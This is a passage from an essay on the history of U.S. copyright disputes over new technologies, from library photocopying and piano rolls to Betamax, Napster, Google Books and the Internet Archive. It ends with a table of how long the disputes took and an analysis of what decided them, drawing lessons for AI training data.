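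The evidence about harm was weaker than the majority acknowledged. National spending on medical research rose from about $160 million in 1950 to $2.7 billion in 1970, so medical journals would probably have gained subscribers even if photocopying lost them some. Measuring the harm required an estimate of how many subscriptions they would have sold without photocopying. The publisher was in the best position to make that estimate but never tried. Judge Davis wrote that his conclusion rested on all the circumstances together, but a notice in a journal of the Association of College & Research Libraries called the unproven injury the key factor.

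The publisher appealed, and in *Williams & Wilkins Co v. United States* (1975) the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment "by an equally divided Court" in a one-sentence opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun took no part and gave no reason, though he had once been the Mayo Clinic's lawyer and the Mayo Foundation had supported the libraries in the lower court. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place but sets no precedent, so after seven years of litigation the rule for other libraries was still uncertain.

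### What Congress allowed

Congress was already rewriting the copyright statute. Teachers and librarians wanted a broad exemption for education and research, while publishers and authors wanted a license for every copy. In the conference talk *Generative AI*, Samuelson (2025) describes the two sides as being at "war". The 1976 act gave each side part of what it wanted.

Section 107, the fair use provision, opens with examples of purposes that may qualify, including "teaching (including multiple copies for classroom use), scholarship, or research". Copying for these purposes is not always lawful, and a court still has to weigh the section's fair use factors.

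Section 108 gave libraries more certain legal protection. It applies to libraries that are open to the public or to outside researchers and that do not copy for commercial advantage. Such a library may, without payment, copy one article from a journal issue for a reader who wants it for private study, and the reader may keep the copy. This was close to what the two Bethesda libraries had been doing, except that Congress excluded "systematic" copying. Libraries may still exchange copies, but not so many that the copies replace subscriptions.

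Congress did not say how many copies that would be. In 1974 it had created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which worked out a guideline in time for the final committee report. Each calendar year, a library could request up to five copies of articles published in any one journal within the last five years. If it needed more, it should subscribe or get permission. The limit was arbitrary, but librarians could apply it without legal advice, and many still follow it.

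Representatives of schools, authors and publishers also negotiated guidelines for teachers, which the House committee printed in its report. A teacher may hand out copies of a complete article of fewer than 2,500 words, or of an excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10 percent of a longer work, whichever is less. The copying must be the teacher's own idea, and there must be too little time to ask for permission. A course may do this no more than nine times a term, and the copies may not add up to an anthology that replaces a textbook. Professors' organizations objected that these limits were far too tight for universities. The guidelines are not part of the statute, but they set a minimum amount of copying that the publishers accepted as safe.

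Congress also barred courts from awarding statutory damages against a library or nonprofit school, or its staff, if they reasonably but wrongly believed that their copying was fair use. Statutory damages are fixed sums payable without proof of loss.

The exemptions left out most companies. CONTU's 1978 final report recommended no compulsory license for photocopying. According to Samuelson, the commission saw no need for one at the time but hoped that private licensing would develop.

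### A place to pay

Such a system had just opened. The House committee had urged publishers and libraries as early as 1967 to work out practical arrangements for permissions. In January 1978, as the new act took effect, a nonprofit called the Copyright Clearance Center began to collect fees. Publishers printed a code and a price on the first page of each article. A company that photocopied the article reported the copy and paid the center, which deducted a charge and passed the rest on to the publisher.

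Few companies wanted to log every copy they made, so in 1983 the center added an annual license. It surveyed a company's copying for a limited period, estimated a year's total and charged one fee in advance. The license resembled ASCAP's blanket license, and its sampling also gave poor estimates for rarely used works. Unlike ASCAP, the center let each publisher set its own price.

When a company thought its copying was fair, the center had no court victories like ASCAP's to cite, and the only major decision had favored the copiers. Publishers sued American Cyanamid and Squibb in the early 1980s, and both settled and agreed to use the center. In 1985 publishers sued Texaco, which did not settle.

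### One chemical engineer's files

Texaco had between 400 and 500 research scientists, and most or all of them presumably photocopied articles. The two sides agreed to examine one scientist, chosen at random, instead of all of them. He was Donald Chickering, an engineer at Texaco's research center in Beacon, New York, who studied catalysis, the speeding up of chemical reactions. The publishers picked eight complete articles from his files, all from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Chickering had seen most of them when the library passed the journal around, and had made or requested photocopies to keep for later. He never used five of the eight. Texaco at first subscribed to one copy of the journal for the center, then two from 1983 and three from 1988.

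Judge Pierre Leval ruled for the publishers in 1992, and the Second Circuit affirmed by two votes to one in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994). Chief Judge Jon Newman limited the decision to "institutional, systematic" copying by a company's scientists. He wrote that a professor or independent scientist who copied an article for personal research might well be acting lawfully.

Like the copies in *Williams & Wilkins*, Texaco's were single copies of whole scientific articles, made for researchers who filed them away, from journals that paid their authors nothing. The outcomes differed partly because NIH was a public agency working on disease, while Texaco was an oil company trying to improve its products. But Newman thought this difference did not settle the case, and the evidence of lost sales was weak, as it had been in 1973. Texaco would probably not have bought many more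 subscriptions, because a year's subscription is a poor way to get a spare copy of one article.

The lost license fees turned the market factor against Texaco. Texaco replied that this was the circular reasoning the Court of Claims had rejected. Newman conceded that counting every unpaid fee would make the market factor favor the owner in every case. He therefore counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Critics do not buy licenses to quote the books they review, so an author cannot claim those fees as a loss, but companies could and did buy licenses to photocopy articles. In Newman's view, a use becomes less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it, and the reasoning would be circular only if the existence of a way to pay decided the whole case. He added that Congress had encouraged the creation of a clearinghouse.

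Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought photocopying an article for one's own files was an ordinary part of research, like taking notes. He argued that the majority was rejecting the fair use defense because of the market for licenses, but that this market could not take firm shape until courts rejected the defense. Only some publishers had asked for license fees, and he saw no agreement among publishers that they should do so.

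Newman's test reduces the problem but does not remove it. A working market shows that payment is practical, and one good reason for excusing a use is that asking permission would cost more than the use is worth. On that view, which Samuelson also finds in the decision, the Copyright Clearance Center had cured a market failure. But a market can also grow out of caution, because, as Lee (2010) argues in *Technological Fair Use*, the vagueness of fair use may lead people to ask for permission they do not need. When companies bought licenses because they feared a lawsuit, their payments became evidence that the license was normal and weakened the defense of a company that thought it owed nothing. Copyright owners and AI developers are now arguing over the same point.

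The contrast with the earlier case was also less sharp than Newman made it. Williams & Wilkins already sold licenses to reprint houses and a copying service, and had offered them to libraries. It earned $6,000 to $7,000 a year from individual permissions. By the 1990s a company could buy permission for many publishers' journals at once, which no single publisher could have offered. That is a real difference, but owners can create it by organizing.

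Wagoner (1995), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, criticized the court for relying too much on the Copyright Clearance Center but expected the ruling to become a powerful precedent. Publishers were pleased. Sources quoted in Hoke's *Copyright Decision Should Protect Scientific Publishers* thought scientists would benefit too, because journals with more secure finances would keep printing their work. Texaco settled in 1995, before the Supreme Court decided whether to hear the case. It paid more than $1 million and took out a license from the center.

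### Course packets

Meanwhile the publishers had moved against copy shops. By the 1980s many professors were assigning a packet of chapters and articles instead of a textbook. They gave the readings to a shop near campus, which copied and bound them and sold the packets to students.

Kinko's was the leading chain. In *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), eight publishers sued over packets from two of its New York stores, which contained excerpts of 14 to 110 pages from twelve books. Judge Constance Baker Motley found no fair use because Kinko's had made the packets to earn money, whatever students did with them, and because they competed with the books and with the publishers' sale of permissions. She awarded $510,000 in statutory damages. Kinko's could not use the protection for honest mistakes, which covers only nonprofit schools, libraries and similar institutions.

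James Smith, who owned Michigan Document Services in Ann Arbor, thought Motley was wrong and went on selling packets without paying. Three publishers sued him. He lost in the trial court, won before a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit, and lost again in November 1996, when all thirteen judges of that court reheard the case and voted eight to five for the publishers.

Smith argued that he only did for the students what they could lawfully do for themselves. The Georgia Attorney General, in a brief supporting him, insisted that Congress meant the phrase "multiple copies for classroom use" literally. Judge David Nelson, writing for the majority, treated the phrase as an example of what may be fair. He left open whether students could make the copies themselves, but treated a shop that sells copies at a profit differently. Nelson answered the circularity objection by pointing out that most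 of Smith's competitors paid for permission and that the three publishers together were collecting almost $500,000 a year in fees. The dissenters replied, as Jacobs had, that the publishers were entitled to those fees only if the copying was unlawful.

The court did set aside the finding that Smith had infringed willfully, because the law had been uncertain enough for a reasonable person to disagree with the publishers. After 1996, large copy shops could no longer make that argument. They bought permissions, often through the Copyright Clearance Center, and passed the cost on to students.

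### Georgia State's electronic reserves

Universities then began to distribute course readings online instead of through copy shops. At Georgia State University, professors posted book excerpts on a password-protected site, and their students downloaded them. In 2008 Cambridge University Press and two other academic publishers sued university officials, with financial help from the Copyright Clearance Center and the publishers' trade association. If the reasoning of the copy-shop cases applied to a nonprofit university, most unlicensed course readings in the country would infringe copyright.

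The trial judge, Orinda Evans, treated 10 percent of a short book, or one chapter of a longer one, as a safe amount, and found only five infringements among the dozens of excerpts. In *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back. It rejected any fixed percentage, and it rejected counting which side had won more of the fair use factors. It also thought the threat to sales was serious because the excerpts served much the same purpose as the books.

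The court sided with the university on other points. It would not apply the copy-shop rulings directly, because those defendants had copied for profit, and it held that the 1976 classroom guidelines did not set an upper limit on fair use. The court counted an available license against the university but did not treat it as decisive. Where a publisher had not offered a license for digital excerpts of a particular book, the court saw little reason to think the publisher had lost any fees, and the market factor could favor the university.

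Evans reviewed the excerpts twice more, and in 2020 she again found that most of them were fair use. After twelve years of litigation, the publishers had not established that a university needs a license for everything it assigns.

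## Piano rolls, home video, file sharing and book scanning

Aircraft, radio and photocopying are only three cases, and anyone who knows how disputes ended can choose examples to support almost any forecast for AI. Someone could predict that owners will collect fees by looking only at photocopying by companies, or that they will get nothing by looking only at high-altitude flight. Four more copyright disputes make the test fairer, partly because they ended so differently. Composers got a regulated royalty from piano rolls, and film studios got nothing from home taping. Record companies shut down the services that let people swap songs online. Authors got nothing from Google's book search after a judge rejected a deal that would have paid them.

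### Piano rolls and the two-cent royalty

A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper, and each hole lets air into a duct that sounds a note. By 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 of these instruments, and factories made more than a million rolls that year. A roll maker could work from the printed score, copy a competitor's roll, or record somebody's playing, usually without paying the composer.

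The songwriter Harry Kennedy brought the first suit over piano rolls in 1888 and lost. Yet Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) describes court files showing that one manufacturer had already paid him a license fee in 1882. That manufacturer later became part of the Aeolian Company, the largest maker of player pianos, which paid for the next important lawsuit.

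In 1902 the Boston publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company, a seller of player pianos, over rolls of two songs, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". Aeolian was in the same industry as Apollo but stood to gain if White-Smith won. It had signed contracts with more than 80 publishers that gave it exclusive rights to make rolls of their music, if such rights turned out to exist. A victory for White-Smith would have cut Aeolian's competitors off from much of the popular music of the day.

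The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* on February 24, 1908. Justice Day defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most witnesses agreed that even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, so he treated the roll as part of a machine. He conceded that manufacturers were using compositions without paying for them, but thought this was a matter for Congress.

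Justice Holmes accepted the result because earlier rulings supported it, but he thought that in principle anything that mechanically reproduced the composer's arrangement of sounds should count as a copy. The 1976 act comes close to his position, since it covers any object from which a person can perceive the work with the aid of a machine. An AI developer therefore cannot escape liability merely because nobody can read a model's weights.

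Just over a year after the ruling, Congress passed *An Act to Amend and Consolidate the Acts Respecting Copyright* (1909), which let a composer refuse to allow any mechanical reproduction of a song. But once the composer had made or permitted one roll or record of it, anyone else could make their own by paying two cents a copy. The new right covered only music published after July 1, 1909, which excluded "Kentucky Babe".

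Representative Currier (1909) explained in *The House Report 1 on the Copyright Act of 1909* why composers did not get a full veto. His committee had planned to give them one until it saw the contracts with the 80 publishers, which ran for at least 35 years, and feared a "mechanical-music trust". Economists usually defend compulsory licenses as a way to avoid needing permission from too many owners, as with the parcels of Guidacres, but in 1909 the worry was that a single buyer would control most of the rights. Something similar could happen with training data if a few rich developers signed exclusive deals with the big publishers.

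The committee also considered whether a compulsory license was constitutional. It reasoned that because Congress was creating a new right, it could attach any conditions it chose.

Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in 2005 that the license rate stayed at two cents until January 1, 1978 (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*). Hardly anyone used the license, but it capped private deals, since a record company had no reason to pay more than the price at which it could take the song anyway. Composers nevertheless got used to the system, and when the Copyright Office proposed abolishing the license in 1961, they and their publishers opposed the idea.

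The Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025) put the 2026 rate for records and downloads at 13.1 cents a song, and Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) reported 13.6 cents for 2027. Two cents in 1913, when the official consumer price index begins, bought about as much as 68 cents does now, so by that measure the royalty is worth around a fifth of what it was.

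### Home video and the Betamax rule

Sony's Betamax recorder had its own television tuner and a timer, so it could record one channel while its owner watched another or was out of the house. Universal and Disney sued Sony in Los Angeles in 1976, seeking damages, Sony's profits, and an injunction against making and selling the machine. To avoid attacking their own audience, they named only one viewer as a defendant, a client of their law firm, and asked for nothing from him. Lee notes that Universal's parent company had developed a rival videodisc player, which could not record.

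The studios had to prove both that viewers were infringing and that Sony had secondary liability, meaning legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. The appeals court reversed in 1981 and suggested that a continuing royalty might be a better remedy than a ban.

The Supreme Court heard the case twice and ruled for Sony by five votes to four on January 17, 1984. According to Lee, a majority had favored the studios after the first argument. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens found no copyright precedent for making a seller liable just because it knew that some customers might infringe. He borrowed a rule from patent law and concluded that selling copying equipment is not infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Otherwise, Stevens reasoned, copyright owners would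 in effect control the sale of the machine. He also rejected the proposed royalty because the studios would be licensing a monopoly over recorders that Congress had never given them.

The Betamax passed this test partly because many owners of programs did not object to home taping. Officials from the professional sports leagues testified that they had no complaint, and so did Fred Rogers, host of the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*. A public station in Los Angeles published a guide to 107 programs and allowed at least some taping of 62 of them. Universal and Disney together owned well under a tenth of the programs on television.

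The Court also held that recording a free broadcast at home to watch later, known as time-shifting, was fair use even without the copyright owner's consent. Each side had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978, and both found that time-shifting was the main use. In Sony's survey, more than 80 percent of owners were watching at least as much television as before. The studios offered opinions about future losses, but the trial judge found no likelihood of harm. Stevens held that when a copy is noncommercial, the copyright owner must show that harm is likely.

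Justice Blackmun, who had not taken part in the photocopying case, wrote for the four dissenters. He thought fair use was meant for productive copying, such as a scholar's quotations, and that for ordinary copying the owner should have to show only a potential for harm. He had a point that a 1978 survey could show little, since recorders were still rare. Many of the people surveyed were building tape libraries, and the Court did not decide whether that was lawful.

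Copyright owners received nothing for home taping. Samuelson describes bills in Congress that would have exempted it or imposed a compulsory license, but Congress waited for the Supreme Court and never enacted either. Meanwhile, the number of American homes with a video recorder rose from 475,000 to 5 million, which would have made a ban very unpopular.

Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, had told Congress that the video recorder was as dangerous to film producers as the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. The studios later earned more from home video than from theaters. Lee puts consumer spending on tapes and discs between 1981 and 2006 at $343.2 billion, and thinks much of the business might never have existed if the Court had upheld a ban.

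That is a good argument against bans, but a weaker one against requiring payment. The appeals court had suggested a royalty, which might have added a few dollars to the price of each recorder. The studios' home video income came from films they released on tape themselves, and people would presumably have bought or rented those anyway. It is also hard to see what new product a language model trained on a novelist's books would let the novelist sell, as the recorder let studios sell tapes.

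### A levy that missed the computer

Digital audio tape, which makes copies as good as the original, alarmed the music industry in the late 1980s. A study for Congress had found that four in ten Americans taped music at home, so a ban on all private copying was unrealistic. The songwriter Sammy Cahn and several publishers sued Sony in 1990 to keep the new recorders off the American market. They dropped the case in return for legislation that became the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

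The act barred record companies and songwriters from suing people for copying music at home for their own use. In return, manufacturers had to pay 2 percent of the price of each digital audio recorder, usually no more than $8, and 3 percent of the price of blank digital tapes and discs. The money went into a fund for record companies, performers, songwriters and publishers. Recorders also had to include a circuit that blocked copies of copies.

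Computer companies had persuaded Congress to leave hard drives out of the act. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket-sized MP3 player, and record companies sued under the act to block it. They lost in 1999 because the Rio took its songs from a computer's hard drive, so it did not meet the act's definition of a digital audio recorder. Few consumers bought digital tape recorders, and home copying moved to computers, whose makers owed no levy. The levy is still law but brings in very little. Germany, which has charged a levy on recording equipment since 1965, avoided this problem by extending it to computers and phones.

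### Napster and Grokster

Napster appeared in June 1999. A user who installed the program could share a folder of MP3 files with everyone else on the network. Napster's servers held only an index of who had which songs, and the files passed directly from one user's computer to another. Record companies sued that December.

In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster's users were infringing and that Napster was liable for it. Napster had argued that people were sampling songs before buying them, or downloading songs they already owned on CD. The court answered that downloaders kept complete, permanent copies for free. It also accepted evidence that Napster was reducing album sales near colleges and making it harder for the record companies to sell their own downloads.

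Napster also relied on the Betamax ruling. The judges agreed that its software could have lawful uses, but they distinguished it from Sony, which had no further contact with its customers after a sale. Napster ran the index every day, knew about particular infringing files and could have blocked them. The record companies turned down Napster's offer of $1 billion over five years. Napster went offline in July 2001 because it could not filter out copyrighted songs well enough to satisfy the trial judge, and it filed for bankruptcy the next year.

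Engineers had already built networks with no central index. In programs such as Grokster and Morpheus, searches passed among users' computers, so the companies that gave away the software did not know who was copying what. Two lower courts held that the Sony ruling therefore protected these companies from liability.

The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously in June 2005. Justice David Souter wrote that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. He found plenty of evidence of that aim. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, neither had tried to develop a filter, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as use of the software grew. The film and music companies' expert had estimated that about 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted.

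Souter left the Betamax rule as it was. In separate opinions, six other justices split three to three on whether Grokster would have lost under that rule too, so it remained unclear how much lawful use counts as substantial. Souter's test depends on intent, and a more careful company could leave less evidence of it in its emails.

Grokster shut down that November and agreed to pay $50 million. The copyright owners had used their veto, but people went on sharing files with BitTorrent, which no single company controls. Record companies sued or threatened more than 30,000 individuals before giving up the campaign in 2008. They later tried to hold internet providers responsible, and their case against Cox Communications reached the Supreme Court. According to Samuelson, proposals to legalize noncommercial file sharing in return for a levy also failed.

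American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and the middle of the 2010s and recovered only when subscription streaming caught on. Peters had partly foreseen this when she told the Senate, two weeks after the *Grokster* ruling, that most file sharers would switch to a legal service if it offered as much music. The legal services could not offer as much because they had to negotiate with publishers and record companies separately, and they left out the songs they failed to clear. The lawsuits removed the companies that profited from infringement, but the owners' income depended on selling something about as convenient as file sharing.

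### Google's scanned books

In 2004 Google began scanning whole books from large research libraries without asking the authors. A user could type in a phrase and learn which books contained it and how often. For most books still in copyright, Google also showed up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page. The Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued in the autumn of 2005.

The two sides agreed on a settlement in 2008. Google would pay about $60 for each book it had already scanned, and could sell access to complete books unless the copyright owners opted out. A new registry would collect 63 percent of the revenue for the owners, and Google would keep 37 percent. The registry would have been something like ASCAP for books, created by a class action instead of by Congress.

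Judge Denny Chin refused to approve a revised settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the settlement would have let Google sell entire books for years. It would have bound owners who never came forward, and only Google would have been able to sell the many books whose owners nobody could find. Chin thought Congress should decide such questions. In 2010, Lee had seen the settlement as a bad sign for fair use, because even a company as rich as Google did not want to test the defense in court. Chin's decision left Google little choice but to test it, and Google won.

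Chin ruled for Google in 2013, and the Second Circuit affirmed in October 2015. Pierre Leval, who had ruled against Texaco as a trial judge and introduced the term "transformative use" in a 1990 article, wrote the opinion. He held that search was highly transformative because its purpose was to provide information about books, which Google could not do without copying them whole. He reasoned that owning their words does not give authors the exclusive right to supply information about them.

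The snippets were a harder question, since they did show readers some of the text. Leval relied on the limits Google had built in. Google permanently blocked one page in ten and at least one snippet on each remaining page, and it showed none from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a snippet might be all a reader wanted. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks trying to piece books together and never got more than 16 percent of one, in scattered fragments. Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, for instance when a student needed only a date. But he thought the loss would be small and would usually involve facts, which copyright does not protect.

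The authors who sued Google argued that they were losing license fees, as the publishers who sued Texaco had. Samuelson reports that the courts found a licensing market for this kind of use too speculative to defeat fair use. She now thinks AI training is more like Google's scanning than like photocopying, because in both cases a machine processes the books and nobody reads the copies. The comparison is good for the copying but weaker for the output, because an AI model can write a cookbook and Google's index could not.

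The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, more than ten years after it began. The publishers had settled privately in 2012, and the authors who continued the lawsuit received nothing. When the Copyright Office proposed a collective license for scanned books, the responses were overwhelmingly negative. Samuelson points out that by then everybody was using Google's book search.

The authors did worse than they would have under the 2008 settlement, though perhaps not by much. Most of the books were out of print and might have sold few subscriptions, and copyright owners kept the right to stop Google from selling the full text.

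### The Internet Archive's lending library

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also scanned printed books, but it lent out the scans for people to read. Under a system it called controlled digital lending, one person at a time could borrow a scan for each printed copy that the Archive or a partner library owned. In March 2020, when the pandemic had closed most libraries, the Archive suspended this limit. Four large publishers, including Hachette, sued in June over 127 books, challenging both the ordinary and the emergency lending.

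The publishers won their case against the Internet Archive in the trial court in 2023 and in the Second Circuit in September 2024. The appeals court held that the Archive's lending was not transformative because it gave people whole books to read, as the publishers do. The court accepted that the Archive, a nonprofit, was not acting commercially, but still ruled against the lending. Publishers already licensed electronic books to libraries, and the Archive offered a free substitute for those licenses.

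Neither side had solid figures on lost sales. The lack of figures had hurt the copyright owners in the 1973 photocopying case and the Betamax case, but here it hurt the Archive, because the court held that whoever claims fair use must show that the market will not suffer. The court also thought that widespread free lending of this kind would obviously do harm. This is hard to reconcile with the Betamax ruling, which also concerned noncommercial copies of whole works but put the burden of proof on the owners. The better explanation for the different results is probably that viewers were taping programs the studios had already let them watch for free, while the publishers were charging libraries for the same books.

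The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. By then it had already withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending.

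## How long the disputes took and what decided them

Thirteen of the disputes over new machines have ended in a durable rule. Federal appeals courts settled three of them without a Supreme Court ruling or a new statute, and these count because the questions stayed closed afterward. The thirteen exclude two smaller disputes. Aereo was trying to get around a rule that Congress had already made for cable, and the Georgia State case ended in a trial-court ruling that binds no other university.

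Each duration is the end year minus the start year. When the filing date of the first suit is unclear, the table gives the year of the first decision.

| Dispute | First commercial use | First suit | First high-court ruling | Durable rule and who made it | Years to the rule from first use, first suit, high-court ruling | Ending and what the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls | by 1882 | 1888 | 1908 | 1909, Congress | 27, 21, 1 | Price: two cents a copy |
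| Aircraft over land | 1914 | 1923 | 1946 | 1946, Supreme Court | 32, 23, 0 | Free at altitude; price for low, frequent flights, based on the land's lost value |
| Radio frequencies | 1920 | 1926 | none before the rule | 1927, Congress | 7, 1, – | State control: temporary licenses, no ownership |
| Songs on radio | 1920 | 1923 | 1931 | 1950, antitrust decree | 30, 27, 19 | Price: a share of station revenue, which a court can review |
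| Records on radio | 1920 | 1937 | none | 1971, Congress | 51, 34, – | Free: nothing for over-the-air broadcasts |
| Cable television | 1948 | 1960 | 1968 | 1976, Congress | 28, 16, 8 | Price: a percentage of receipts |
| Photocopying by libraries | 1959 | 1968 | 1975 (tie) | 1976, Congress | 17, 8, 1 | Free within limits |
| Photocopying by companies and copy shops | 1959 | 1980 | none | 1996, appeals courts | 37, 16, – | Veto: license fees, mostly through the Copyright Clearance Center |
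| Home taping of music | 1966 | 1990 | none | 1992, Congress | 26, 2, – | Price: a small levy on digital recorders and blank media |
| Home video | 1975 | 1976 | 1984 | 1984, Supreme Court | 9, 8, 0 | Free |
| File-sharing services | 1999 | 1999 | 2005 | 2005, Supreme Court | 6, 6, 0 | Veto: shutdowns and settlements |
| Google's book search | 2004 | 2005 | none | 2015, appeals court | 11, 10, – | Free |
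| Internet Archive's book lending | 2011 | 2020 | none | 2024, appeals court | 13, 4, – | Veto: the lending of the publishers' books stopped |

### Three clocks

The median dispute ended 26 years after first commercial use, with a range of 6 to 51 years. Measured from the first lawsuit, the median was 10 years and the range was 1 to 34. Only seven of the disputes had a Supreme Court ruling before or at their end. Those seven ended a median of one year after the Court's first ruling, though the dispute over songs on radio took 19 years.

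These figures depend heavily on what counts as the end of a dispute. Congress opened the navigable air to planes in 1926, twenty years before the Causby ruling, and airlines built their business under that statute, so an airline could fairly have called the matter settled then. A family living beside a runway might have said it ended in 1962, when the Supreme Court decided who had to pay them. Radio had no such gap between statute and ruling, because Congress passed the Radio Act about three months after an Illinois judge ruled for the Chicago Tribune's station, before the Supreme Court had a chance to rule.

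The end of the dispute over songs on radio is harder to date. The Sixth Circuit held in 1925 that a broadcast was a public performance, and a lawyer could date the end to that ruling. Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, treats the conflict as open until the amended antitrust decree of 1950, because the stations kept fighting by other means. They backed a 1924 Senate bill to exempt them from copyright and a 1930s bill to abolish statutory damages, and they got ten state legislatures to pass laws against ASCAP. With 1926 as the end date for aircraft and 1925 for songs, the median time from first use falls by half, to 13 years. The median time from the first suit falls only from 10 years to 8, so it is the better figure to rely on.

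*How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (Rosenblatt and Singer, 2026) measures the time differently for six music technologies, from when each became a mass medium to the last significant change in the law. Phonograph records took 70 years, radio 71, home taping 18, digital files 12, on-demand streaming 17 and services such as YouTube 8. Radio's figure is so high because the count runs to 1995, when recordings gained a performance right on digital services.

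They conclude that the law has been catching up faster, but warn that six cases are very few. Another reason for caution is that a list of disputes over recent technologies will contain only short ones if it leaves out those that are unfinished. YouTube, for example, opened in 2005, so a dispute about it could not yet have lasted 70 years.

### Why the parties did not settle sooner

Lawsuits usually settle when both sides can guess what a court will do. Wu argues that disputes over new ways of distributing works are harder to predict. A major new distribution technology appears perhaps once a decade, so there is little experience to go on, and the courts, Congress, the FCC and antitrust lawyers may each favor a different side. Both sides therefore have reason to keep spending on total victory.

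In 1971 the main cable, broadcasting and program companies agreed on a compromise in which cable companies would accept some copyright liability in return for looser FCC rules. But some cable companies went back to Congress to ask for continued immunity, while producers kept up their lawsuit over distant signals. The producers lost in 1974, and Congress enacted the copyright half of the compromise in 1976. It probably helped that by 1966 broadcasters had a stake in 30 percent of cable companies, since a company that owns part of both businesses has more to gain from a royalty than from a ban.

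Some disputes lost their importance. Rosenblatt and Singer observe that copyright owners tend to stop pressing for new laws once their income moves elsewhere. The record industry worried most about cassettes in the late 1970s, but compact discs, which at first nobody could copy onto another disc at home, soon drew buyers away from cassettes. Subscription streaming later did much the same to downloads. Owners did not get the law they wanted in either case.

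### What might have predicted the endings

Economists usually begin with the cost of bargaining. Airlines, cable systems and Google all needed the consent of more owners than they could reasonably approach, and in each case the owners lost their veto. File sharing was different. Legal music services could not get permission for enough songs, yet the owners kept their veto and used it to close Napster and Grokster. Records on radio are also an exception, because a few large companies made most of the popular records, which should have made bargaining easier, but they still got nothing. Piano rolls do not fit either, since Congress was worried about a single buyer. The cost of bargaining also does not predict whether owners will be paid, since cable systems pay a royalty and Google does not.

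Whether a licensing system already existed is a better predictor of how courts ruled, though it is little help in predicting what legislatures did. ASCAP was founded before broadcasting began, the Copyright Clearance Center was selling permissions before publishers sued Texaco, and publishers were licensing electronic books to libraries before they sued the Internet Archive. Owners won all of those cases. They got nothing for home video or book search, where nobody was selling a comparable permission on any scale. The exception is Georgia State, where licenses were on sale but the judge found most of the copying fair. Composers were paid for piano rolls and film producers for cable without any such system, but Congress set the price in both cases.

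Another possible deciding factor is whether the new product replaces the original. This explains why Napster and the Internet Archive lost, and why Google's book search, which showed too little text to replace a book, won. It does not explain why courts let libraries photocopy complete articles and viewers tape complete programs, or why a radio station can play a whole record and owe the performer nothing.

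Proof of loss did not consistently decide these disputes. The Causbys proved their loss and were paid, but the American Bond & Mortgage Company lost a radio station and got nothing. Publishers beat Texaco and the Internet Archive without good evidence of lost sales. Lack of proof did hurt owners in the library photocopying and Betamax cases, so it seems to matter mainly when owners have no license to point to.

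Public dependence on a technology before the final judgment strongly predicts that the technology will survive, as planes, cable, video recorders and Google's search did. Politicians noticed this dependence. In Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript from a center at the University of Colorado, Samuelson recounts that while the Betamax case was pending, whenever a sponsor wanted to discuss a home taping bill, other members of Congress walked out so that there would be no quorum.

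File sharing is the obvious exception, since Napster closed despite its popularity. But its users moved to networks that nobody could close, so dependence may protect a habit more reliably than it protects a company. Depoorter argues in *Technology and uncertainty* that long periods of unsettled law also encourage hostility to copyright and push people toward self-help.

The national interest predicts very little about how these disputes were decided. The government had to pay for flying bombers over a farm in wartime, while medical researchers got their photocopies free. Home video recording was also free, though it had no claim to national importance. In the cable dispute, officials thought the national interest lay in protecting local stations, and that view counted against cable for years.

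Those FCC rules do give some evidence of what happens when a rival holds a veto. From 1966 a cable system needed a waiver to bring distant stations into the 100 largest markets, which in practice meant the consent of local broadcasters. Wu cites a study that found they agreed to only one waiver between 1968 and 1972. This suggests that whether the owners want to be paid or want to keep the newcomer out also helps predict the outcome. Wu mentions the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg's view that judges in the early radio cases saw no risk that ASCAP wanted to destroy radio, which may have made it easier to rule for the songwriters. The Hollywood studios, by contrast, wanted an injunction against the Betamax, and they lost.

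Two cases fit this idea poorly. Williams & Wilkins asked for two cents a page and got nothing, and the record companies refused Napster's $1 billion offer and still won.

None of these predictors fits every dispute. Whether a licensing system exists best predicts how courts rule, and public dependence best predicts whether a technology survives. The two can conflict. When owners have built a working market and millions of people already use the product, the likely compromise is that owners are paid but can't block the use of their work, roughly as happened with ASCAP and radio stations.

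### Congress after a loss and after a win

Copyright owners have gained more from Congress after losing in court than after winning. Composers lost the piano roll case in 1908, and Congress gave them a royalty in 1909. Producers lost cable cases in 1968 and 1974 and received a royalty in 1976. Publishers lost the library photocopying case in 1973, but the 1976 act gave them little more than a limit on systematic copying.

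When copyright owners won in court, Congress did not move quickly to help the losers. Broadcasters spent the 1920s and 1930s trying to undo the songwriters' victory, but no bill passed. Congress also passed no statute to reverse *Texaco*, the copy-shop rulings or *Grokster*. Outside copyright, Congress did respond to owners' wins. It widened the definition of navigable airspace twelve years after *Causby*, and it overrode the Tribune's win in radio almost at once.

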